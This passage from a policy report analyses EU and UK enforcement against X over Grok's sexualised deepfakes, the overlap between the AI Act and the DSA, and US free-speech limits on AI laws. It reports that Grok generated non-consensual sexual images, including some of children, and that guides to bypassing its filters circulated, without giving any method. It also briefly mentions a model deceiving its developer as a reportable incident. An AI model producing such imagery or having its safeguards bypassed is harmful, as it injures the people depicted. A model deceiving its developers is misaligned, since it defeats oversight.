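To count images of children, the researchers used AI to find likely ones and then checked by hand that the person shown was clearly under 18. They found 101 in their sample, which they scaled up to about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

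The estimates are good evidence of how many sexualised images Grok produced, but much weaker evidence of how many were illegal. The researchers' definition of "sexualised" includes a person in swimwear. They did not see the users' requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell who had consented, which pictures were already sexualised before Grok changed them, or which showed no real person. Many of the 3 million images would probably fall outside the EU's new ban on intimate imagery. Some later accounts describe all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate does not, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing such material.

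X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. By then most of the images in the estimate were at least a week old.

### The Commission's case and X's risk reports

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the proceedings concern two duties. One is to assess and reduce the systemic risks of putting Grok into X, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The other is to do a separate risk assessment before adding features with a critical impact on those risks, and to send it to the Commission.

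Whether X met its duty to assess new features in advance should be much easier to judge, because that depends on whether it wrote a report on Grok's image tools and sent it before release. To decide whether X's safeguards were reasonable and proportionate, the Commission has to establish what X knew, what other companies were doing and what better filters would have cost.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that none of the three yearly reports X has published so far mentions or assesses Grok as a risk. X has used Grok in various ways since 2024, to generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The omission therefore suggests most about how X saw the matter when it occurs in the later reports.

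X might argue in its defence that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between the two, distinguished three variants of Grok, and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a "related system" that X had to assess. Yaşar reached a similar conclusion on the related-system argument. The Commission has not yet ruled on the question, and companies will tend to define their services narrowly until someone does.

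The reports give little detail even on the risks they cover. They treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access controls. One report calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classifies its spread as a "low risk item" because X has controls in place. Vergnolle also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

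The Commission receives these assessments, so it could have asked about Grok before the images appeared. An outside reader could see without technical knowledge that a prominent feature was missing from the list.

Vergnolle was still writing about the investigation's outcome as an open matter on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

### Ofcom's case

The British regulator, Ofcom, moved faster at first. It contacted X on 5 January, a week after the surge began, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two weeks before the Commission. It sent its first legally binding requests for information the following week. In February and March, its researchers ran what Digital Policy Alert calls a behavioural audit of X and Grok, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled.

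The investigation covers X as a social network. In its update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of a gap in the Online Safety Act for one-to-one chatbots. However, it was still considering a case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

Two other parts of British law apply more broadly. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Since 6 February, it has also been unlawful to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Someone who gets such an image from the standalone app can therefore be breaking the law even though Ofcom's rules on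 illegal content do not cover the app's provider.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful material without making findings on them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the official case page, reports that before then, accounts without a verified age could in some circumstances still access age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed this fault when Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports that had led to the investigation.

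The case was still open at its last update on 14 October, when Ofcom promised another update by the end of the year. If the evidence indicates a breach, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok kept producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

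Ofcom got quicker results from X on another subject by negotiating. In May 2026 X agreed to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. X's first quarterly report showed that it had met the speed targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how well X was removing the material, which review times do not measure.

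### Grok outside the two main cases

Despite the January restrictions, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's own website in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the filters were circulating openly. The deepfakes' location matters because the Commission's DSA case is about Grok's features inside X, and Ofcom's is about X.

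By September, the main source of trouble on X itself may have shifted from Grok to the platform's users. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk* describes investigations by The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that still found child abuse material on the network. According to the article, X had restricted Grok more tightly but could not control its users. Content law ordinarily deals with what users post, and better safeguards in the model would do little to stop it.

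American states have turned to consumer protection. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two Democratic attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. The states argue, and must still prove in court, that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. This approach avoids the division between model and platform because the complaint is about a badly designed product.

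French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. If they proved that, the missing safeguards would look like a business decision, and a fine would have to exceed the expected gain to deter such a decision.

In the papers for its stock market listing, SpaceX, which now owns the business, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. This is almost four times the only fine the Commission is known to have imposed on X under the DSA.

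### The €120 million fine and the pace of the DSA

The Commission imposed that fine, the first under the DSA, on 5 December 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). The breaches concerned transparency rules and X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered a deceptive design that could expose users to scams. None of them involved Grok. The investigation began in December 2023, so these comparatively simple questions took two years to decide.

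In July 2026, two years and seven months after opening the case, the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches it had fined X for and called them an important step in the right direction, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X meanwhile asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision that imposed the fine. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, arguing that the Commission had tried to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court.

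A harder part of the 2023 investigation into X, on the risks of its recommender systems, was still running when the Commission extended it in January 2026. Other cases have moved at a similar pace. On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. The proceedings began in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can now reply, so a final decision is still some time away.

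| Case | Opened | Latest known result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, checkmarks and transparency (DSA) | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025, now before the General Court | Two years to the fine |
| X, recommender systems (DSA) | December 2023 | Extended in January 2026 | More than two years without a decision |
| Meta, scam advertisements (DSA) | April 2024 | Preliminary findings in December 2026 | Two years and seven months |
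| Grok inside X (DSA) | 26 January 2026 | No decision by early December | More than ten months |
| X, illegal content (Ofcom) | 12 January 2026 | Narrowed in October, no provisional notice by then | Nine months to the last update |

Grok produced the estimated 3 million images in 11 days, but if its case took as long as the one that led to the fine, the decision would come in January 2028. Some of that time is needed because the company has a right to see the evidence and answer it, and because a hurried fine is easier to overturn.

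It is too early to compare the AI Act with the DSA on speed of enforcement. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its powers over model providers for only four months, and none of the DSA cases in the table produced a fine that quickly. The lack of a fine against a model provider by then would therefore not be a sign of weak enforcement. Outsiders may not hear of the first AI cases until they are over, because the articles on the AI Office's powers don't require it to announce that it has opened an investigation. It must publish only decisions that make a company's promises binding or establish a breach.

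### New rules or better use of the old ones

The Grok affair has sharpened a disagreement about whether the law had gaps or regulators already had what they needed. EU legislators wrote in the recitals to the July amendment that nudifying apps had created "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition", and British ministers are extending the Online Safety Act to more chatbots. Vergnolle, however, doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones, and argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value.

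For Grok inside X, the record suggests that Europe needed to enforce its existing law rather than write a new one. The DSA already required X to assess a feature of this importance before launch and to reduce the risk of illegal images. If X did neither, it broke that rule. The duty is also specific enough to enforce. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K (2026) of the Center for Countering Digital Hate describes how the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping and had not examined the dangers of its own service, such as whether its recommender system promoted illegal products. In preliminary findings, the Commission also called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on its platforms "incomplete and arbitrary". A report that leaves out Grok seems at least as deficient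 as Temu's.

The British regulator is also using existing law. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The standalone app is a much better argument for new rules, because Ofcom could not have applied its illegal content duties to pictures that Grok made for one user in private. The new EU ban covers the app, while the DSA's heaviest duties apply only if the Commission designates it or treats it as a related system of X.

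The ban may also be easier to enforce than a duty to manage risk. An official can test a chatbot by typing a request in plain words and reading the reply. In a DSA case, the Commission has to work out what the company should have foreseen and which measures would have been proportionate. Enforcing the ban may still take time, because the AI Office has to judge the safeguards and give the company a hearing.

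Legislation was surprisingly fast by comparison. Parliament and the Council adopted the ban on 8 July 2026, about six months after the images appeared, and it applied from 2 December. The Commission had not decided its own case in that time. The speed was partly luck, because a bill to amend the AI Act was already under way in 2025 and legislators could add the ban to it. The ban came too late for the people in last winter's pictures, whose best hope of seeing the company penalised is under the older laws.

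New rules also do not add investigators. The Commission has to enforce the ban against the same company, under the same political pressure and with whatever staff the budget allows. The American objection to the X fine, that Europe is regulating companies outside its jurisdiction, would apply equally to a fine under the AI Act.

Neither side can take credit for the changes X made in January. X restricted the feature before the Commission opened its case and months before the ban existed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate attributes the first restriction to widespread condemnation, but Ofcom had contacted X four days earlier, and nobody outside the company knows which mattered more. The later findings on Grok's website suggest that public pressure was most effective in the places that got the most public attention.

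The Commission could shorten its own case by first deciding whether X had to assess Grok before launch, and whether it did. It could do this without settling how good the filters should have been. It has already fined X over checkmarks and transparency while continuing the harder investigation of recommender systems, and Ofcom has narrowed its case for much the same reason. A decision would also make clear to every other large platform that a chatbot built into the service belongs in the risk report.

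## How much compliance burden two regimes add

OpenAI trains models in the AI Act's top tier and runs ChatGPT, a designated search engine under the DSA. The AI Act's duties for models already apply, and the DSA's extra duties begin around the end of 2026, so 2027 will be OpenAI's first full year under both sets of duties.

| Duty | AI Act, for the model | DSA, for ChatGPT | Same evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
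| Risk assessment | Before release, with later updates | Every year and before critical new features | Partly |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art tests, including adversarial ones | No separate duty, but testing algorithms can be a mitigation measure | Partly |
| Risk mitigation | Safeguards in and around the model | Measures across the whole service | Partly |
| Independent audit | None | Every year | No |
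| Serious incidents | Track them and report them to the AI Office | No matching duty | No |
| Security | Protect the model and its hardware from intruders | No matching duty | No |
| Reports and documentation | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training material | Report on content moderation twice a year | Hardly |
| Researcher access | None | Data for vetted researchers, and public data for others | No |
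| Advertising archive | None | Public archive of advertisements | No |

Only the first three duties offer much chance to reuse work, and how much can be reused depends on the risk. Suppose OpenAI tests whether a new model can talk people out of voting. It can use the transcripts to help assess both harmful manipulation under the AI Act's Code of Practice and effects on elections under the DSA. A biology test is harder to reuse. Under the Code, evaluators should test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, while the DSA assessment concerns what ChatGPT tells its users with the filters on. OpenAI can therefore reuse the questions, but it has to collect a separate set of answers for each assessment.

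Some evidence is useful under only one law. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the DSA assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers, because the DSA names media pluralism among its risks. They add that OpenAI must also account for its advertising system. Neither subject is among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess.

Because ChatGPT is an AI system, OpenAI must also mark its synthetic output in a machine-readable form. The European Union's amending regulation gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. A company can use the same marks to produce the visible labels that the DSA suggests for deceptive images, so in this case the work for one law reduces the work for the other.

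### The presumption in Recital 118

The AI Act's main safeguard against duplication is Recital 118, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu. A model inside a designated platform or search engine is already subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, so the AI Act's "corresponding obligations" should "be presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption fails if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

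This would save OpenAI little work. The word "corresponding" limits the presumption to duties with a counterpart in the DSA, mainly those to assess and reduce risks. OpenAI would still have to report incidents, secure the model and keep its technical documentation.

The presumption also applies only to the extent that the model is part of the designated service. OpenAI sells other companies access to its models, and an assessment of ChatGPT does not cover a biotechnology firm's use of the same model in its own software. OpenAI still has to assess the model for those customers. A company that used its model only inside its own social network would benefit more from the presumption.

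The exception is also awkward because the recital does not specify who has to identify the risks the DSA does not cover. A company that relies on the presumption and stops testing is unlikely to find them. If it keeps testing to be safe, it does the work the presumption was meant to spare it. If *AI Act and DSA* is right that the DSA does not fully address misalignment and models helping people commit harmful acts, the exception may apply to the most advanced models from the start.

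The presumption has little legal weight because it appears only in the preamble, in Recital 118, and not in any article. In the Nilsson case of 1998, the EU's Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. A recital can help a court choose between two plausible readings of an article, but Article 55 leaves little room for a second reading. It imposes its duties on every provider of a top-tier model and makes no exception for models inside search engines. OpenAI could cite the recital as evidence of good faith and ask for a lower fine, but it would be unwise to skip a model evaluation because of it.

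Legislators could have moved the presumption into an article when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. They did write other devices against duplication into the articles:

- Under Article 42(3), high-risk systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule.
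- Under Article 27(4), an organisation that must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights can refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it.
- Under Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws protect people well enough for some of the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems to be limited.

Legislators added nothing similar for the DSA.

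### Two fines for one failure

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the authorities under both laws, prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). Recital 32 of the July 2026 amendment, which is not binding, says the authorities should respect this rule. It also says they should take account of any fine the same provider has already received for the same conduct through a final decision, so that the total is proportionate to the seriousness of the breaches.

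The rule against double punishment does not always prevent a second fine. In the bpost case of 2022, Belgium's postal regulator and competition authority had both fined the national postal company over the same discount system. The Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may pursue the same conduct under different laws if the laws make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty matches the seriousness of the offences.

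Suppose ChatGPT readily makes nude pictures of real people without their consent. The AI Office could fine OpenAI for selling a system without adequate safeguards, and the Commission's DSA staff could fine it for failing to reduce the risk. Both cases would rest on the same missing safeguards, so the second authority should take the first fine into account. A DSA fine for failing to write a risk assessment would punish a different failure, and OpenAI might have to pay it in full.

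The protection is weaker still because the recital counts only fines imposed by a "final decision". A fine still being challenged in court, as X's DSA fine is, would not yet count.

The July 2026 amendment did not change the AI Act's highest ceilings on fines. The ceiling is the higher of 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover and €35 million for prohibited practices, and the higher of 3 per cent and €15 million for providers of general-purpose models. The DSA's ceiling is 6 per cent, with no fixed alternative. The table applies these rates to a company with an assumed turnover of €20 billion and to one with €200 million that is too large to count as a small or medium-sized enterprise.

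| Breach | Maximum at €20 billion | Maximum at €200 million |
|---|---|---|
| DSA duties | €1.2 billion | €12 million |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | €600 million | €15 million |
| AI Act prohibitions | €1.4 billion | €35 million |
| All three | €3.2 billion | €62 million |

The fixed amounts raise the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million, but they are not minimum fines. This is why the three maximums add up to 16 per cent of turnover for the larger company and 31 per cent for the smaller one.

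The larger company could owe €3.2 billion only if it committed three separate breaches and received the maximum fine for each. In the nude pictures example, the two maximum fines total €2.6 billion before any reduction to avoid double punishment. Actual fines may be far lower. The Commission fined X €120 million and Temu €200 million under the DSA.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to make a company obey a decision or answer questions. The limit is 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the larger company:

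0.05 × €20 billion / 365 ≈ €2.7 million

### What the cost estimates measure

There is little evidence about the cost of compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal for the amendment, acknowledges that there are no reliable calculations of what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply. In 2021, the Commission estimated a cost of about €10,000 for a company with a high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. That estimate does not apply to OpenAI's models, because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later.

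The Commission nevertheless estimated that its proposed changes would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It added up five items:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Removing companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delaying the high-risk rules until standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
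| Moving some supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Reducing paperwork for somewhat larger companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Ending registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

None of these items is the cost of complying with both the AI Act and the DSA. The third comes closest, because it includes systems inside very large platforms and search engines, but the saving goes to public authorities. The Commission assumed that national supervision would need at least 117 officials (ten in each of ten countries and one in each of the other 17), compared with 55 at the AI Office. It also expects companies to save money by dealing with one authority, but doesn't estimate how much.

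Staff training is the largest item in the Commission's estimate and the least well supported. The Commission relied on a survey with 44 responses from companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early. About 36 per cent of those answering the question put their extra costs at up to €10,000 a year. The Commission settled on €1,000 because it reasoned that large companies were overrepresented and that many firms would train staff anyway.

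The final law does not match the estimate either. Companies must still take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although they need not guarantee any particular level. Providers of exempt systems must still register them, but with fewer details. Training made up between half and three quarters of the projected savings, so the projection is not a reliable guide to what the amendment saves.

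The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted savings but left out new costs. For example, companies that had already prepared for the high-risk rules may have to adapt again, and authorities may find enforcement harder with less information. The criticism also applies to the larger estimate in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), which is that a package of changes to rules on AI, data and cybersecurity will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

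In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) compare the AI Act with other digital laws to find duties that repeat or contradict each other. They conclude that many of the duties are reasonable on their own but become duplicative, inconsistent or unclear when they apply to the same company at once. Very large platforms and search engines may have to assess risks under the AI Act and the DSA at the same time, especially if they offer general-purpose models through their service. The study's executive summary gives no cost in euros for these burdens.

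Karathanasis argues in *AI Act and DSA* that vague law can raise costs even where two duties do not overlap. Terms such as "civic discourse" have no clear limits, and the AI Act leaves parts of its test undefined. A company that cannot tell how much assessment is enough will do more than it needs to, which Karathanasis calls "over-assessment". Much of the extra work goes into proving compliance and does little to prevent harm. The argument is plausible, but it is a legal one without cost figures. It also suggests that merging the two laws would not help much if the merged law kept the same vague terms.

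The main concern in both works is the burden on small companies. That concern is reasonable for the EU's digital rules as a whole, but it hardly applies where the top tiers of these two laws overlap, because only very large companies are likely to have both sets of duties. Small firms are more likely to suffer from not knowing which rules apply. When the European Commission asked small and medium-sized companies about difficulties with the AI Act, 30 per cent named uncertainty about its scope and rules. Only 8 per cent named bureaucratic hurdles or duplication, and that answer was not specifically about the DSA.

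No published measurement separates the cost of the overlap from the cost of either law. The cost of the overlap is what a company would save by doing the shared work once:

cost of overlap = AI Act cost + DSA cost − cost of meeting both together

Suppose OpenAI spent €12 million a year on its duties for models and €8 million on the DSA, and each sum included €2 million for the same tests. Doing those tests once would reduce the total from €20 million to €18 million, which is what complying with both laws would cost without the duplication. Real figures would have to come from a company's accounts, broken down by task. Google could probably supply them sooner than OpenAI, since its search engine has been designated under the DSA since 2023 and it also develops advanced models.

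### One assessment or two

Business groups want the EU to accept compliance with one law as compliance with another in more cases. Their case is strongest when companies have to describe the same software in two documents. According to MediaLaws, the Parliament's study found that platforms may have to explain a recommender system to users under the DSA and document its technical workings separately under the AI Act. This duplicates work, and the two accounts may contradict each other. MediaLaws also describes a November 2025 Commission report on how the DSA fits with more than fifty other laws. The report found that most work well together, but that the AI Act was among those most often associated with overlaps or ambiguities. Companies can add that the Commission supervises the top tier of both laws, so they are explaining themselves twice to the same institution.

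The case for two assessments is that they inform different decisions. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has to decide whether its abilities are too dangerous, regardless of who uses it. Once ChatGPT is running, OpenAI has to decide what to change for its users, such as how it answers a teenager in distress or which news sources it cites.

The two assessments also need different readers. Under the DSA, an independent auditor checks a company's work and the company publishes a version of its report, so outsiders can notice gaps such as the absence of Grok from X's reports. Far fewer people should see a detailed account of how a model helped testers with a pathogen. A single report covering both would need a public part and a secret part, so it would be less simple than companies hope.

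A merger could even add work. If legislators kept the stricter rule in each case, the yearly outside audit would extend to the tests of dangerous capabilities, though this might improve safety. The joint assessment that Hacker and colleagues propose would also add work, because it is meant to find risks that separate assessments miss.

Reusing evidence across the two assessments is a better way to reduce duplication than reusing conclusions. OpenAI could keep one file of test results, known failures and safeguards, and use it for both. Neither law prevents a company from using its own tests twice. Legislators could make this safer by copying the new rule on fundamental rights assessments, so that a report under one law could cite the relevant parts of a report under the other. Karathanasis recommends a "once only" principle for the same reason. The Commission could start with a common format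 for describing a model and its tests, which would not require new legislation.

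## Whether separation protects free expression

Supporters of a separate safety law say it keeps the state out of decisions about speech. A regulator that asks only whether a model can help someone build a weapon has no reason to ask what the model says about abortion. Under a law that joins safety and content, an official who can delay a model over its biology test results could also press for changes to its politics, as China's rules allow. California has passed laws of both kinds, and American judges have tested parts of this argument in companies' challenges to several of them.

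### American limits on content law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that makes a company publish a report therefore regulates the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that judges apply to such laws:

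- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that dictate what someone says. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. Most laws survive it.

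The choice of standard decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A 2022 state law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The reports also had to include statistics on the posts they had flagged. California called this a transparency measure because a company with no definition could say so. The trial judge agreed and applied *Zauderer* review.

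The appeals court reversed that decision. It reasoned that the reports were not advertisements and that companies had no economic motive to write them. More importantly, a company would have to reveal its opinion on disputed questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the reporting duty broader than necessary. California could, for example, have asked companies whether they moderated a category of content without making them publish a definition of it. The court did not say that this milder law would be constitutional. It left in place a separate duty to publish terms of service, which X had not challenged on appeal.

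According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the same court had a month earlier blocked a California requirement to report on the risk of exposing children to "harmful" but lawful material. That requirement closely resembles the DSA's risk assessments. An American law that copied the DSA's top layer would probably fail in court, so American legislators have a practical reason to keep safety laws away from content.

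### Two laws against election deepfakes

California lost two more cases in August 2025, for different reasons. AB 2655 required certain platforms to remove "materially deceptive" content about candidates and election officials. Judge John Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services, overrode the whole statute. Courthouse News reported that he did not rule on the free speech arguments and that the ruling covered only X and the video platform Rumble. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any online service.

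A chatbot company could not easily use this defence for its own model's answers, because Section 230 covers information that someone else provided.

The second law, AB 2839, applied to the people who made and shared the fakes. In the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest. Lawmakers had pointed to real cases, such as robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told voters in New Hampshire to stay at home. But the law failed for several reasons:

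- It punished fakes that could harm a candidate and left flattering ones alone, which the judge considered discrimination by viewpoint.
- It required only that harm be "reasonably likely", whereas defamation and fraud law require more concrete harm.
- Anyone who received a fake could sue, even without having suffered any damage.
- The state had narrower options, such as banning false statements about when and where to vote, or letting only candidates who were actually harmed sue.

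Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague. A narrower law against fake polling information might fare better in court, so the ruling leaves states some power to act against deepfakes.

Rules on the design of a service may also survive. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that limits personalised feeds to protect minors, finding that Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown a violation of their First Amendment rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the state, reads the order as holding that addictive features are not protected speech. Judges in these cases are most suspicious of laws that make companies take positions on disputed subjects or punish some opinions more than others, a distinction that does not neatly match the one between safety law and content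 law.

### Safety disclosures count as speech too

No company appears to have challenged SB 53 in court, but a case about another California AI law, AB 2013, could affect it. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued to block the law, and Swift (2026) reports in MLex that the case is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. xAI compares the required information to the recipe for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare it to the ingredients label on a cereal box.

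In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* review, and warned that xAI might still win. xAI argued its appeal on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

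Not all defenders of free speech oppose disclosure laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, supports California in the appeal. It argues that accurate information about commercial products helps people as citizens as well as consumers, and that courts should review such laws leniently.

A ruling on climate reports suggests which disclosures the court may let states require. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that requiring them to report emissions elsewhere in the supply chain, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, was probably unconstitutional (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026)). The ruling fits the advice Sokhansanj and Arnold gave legislators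 in June, to ask companies for facts and not for judgments.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgments. A report that a model deceived its developer on a certain day is mostly factual, but a published framework for catastrophic risk and a summary of the size of that risk contain a good deal of judgment. A developer that considers loss of control science fiction must still explain how it assesses that danger, using the state's definition.

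California can answer that biological weapons are not a partisan subject and that developers describe their methods in their own words, which does distinguish SB 53 from AB 587. But courts have not limited "controversial" to political subjects. Sokhansanj and Arnold point to rulings against mandatory cancer warnings for acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate, where scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about loss of control. Leaving content out of SB 53 makes the law easier to defend but does not exempt it from the First Amendment.

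### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

If a chatbot's output is protected speech, an American law that forbids certain answers has to meet the same standards as a law that bans certain books. A federal judge in Florida considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots and later killed himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its users have a right to receive the chatbot's words.

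Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The ruling was on an early motion in one trial court and does not bind other judges.

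Supporters of separation may not welcome either answer to the question of whether chatbot output is speech. If it is not speech, legislators can regulate what chatbots say with few constitutional limits, and separation loses much of its legal purpose. If it is speech, even a safety law that requires a model to withhold information about viruses may face strict scrutiny. A middle position, in which the chatbot has no rights but its users have a right to read, would still protect most lawful answers. It also fits why people care about the question, since a ban on a chatbot's answer mainly affects the person who asked.

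### Open-ended duties in Europe

European law protects free expression too, but allows proportionate restrictions for purposes such as public safety and the rights of others. The DSA's risk duties would therefore not be invalid in Europe merely because they concern content. European critics object mainly to how open-ended the duties are.

Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, criticize both laws for describing risks in vague terms. They accept that the interests the laws protect are legitimate. But governments often cite public security and public health when they restrict speech, and a company cannot tell from these terms in the DSA how much lawful material it must suppress to avoid a fine. The AI Act's reference to negative effects on "society as a whole" is even vaguer. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata fear that officials could use it against particular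 views on a contested subject such as the war between Israel and Hamas.

They also worry about who enforces the laws. The European Commission is a political body, and the AI Office is part of the department that enforces the DSA. They cite a Politico report that Thierry Breton, the commissioner then in charge, wanted DSA investigations into X's handling of the war, and that these began within weeks. Keeping the two laws separate gives little protection against political pressure if one department enforces both.

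The record since then only partly supports the criticism. The Commission's decision against X concerned checkmarks and transparency, and its fine against Temu concerned illegal products. Neither penalised a company for carrying lawful opinions. However, an investigation can influence a company long before any decision. If X had quietly reduced the reach of posts about the war to please the Commission, the list of fines would not show it.

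The Code of Practice makes the AI Act somewhat less vague by naming four risks. An evaluator can test whether a model helps with a nerve agent without deciding what is good for society. But the Code also requires developers to look for further risks to fundamental rights and society, so the broad wording still matters. A narrower reading of the DSA, which Palumbo discusses, would prevent the Commission from demanding new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful content. Legislators could write the same limit into both laws. This would probably protect speech better than keeping the laws separate, because the limit would bind officials whichever law they used.

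Abiri is more concerned about the power of the few companies that dominate digital media, which would remain even if the state stayed out. Abiri argues that without institutions people trust, debate splits into groups that believe only what comforts them. Some of the proposed remedies, such as more competition and a legal duty of loyalty to users, do not require officials to judge opinions. Another would give local civil society groups a role in moderation policy, which could still restrict speech, depending on which groups a company or government invites.

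### The American case against the DSA

The US government has made two objections to the DSA, one of which is about censorship. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Breton and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress American viewpoints. The Commission condemned the bans, called free expression a fundamental right in Europe, and defended the EU's right to regulate its own market.

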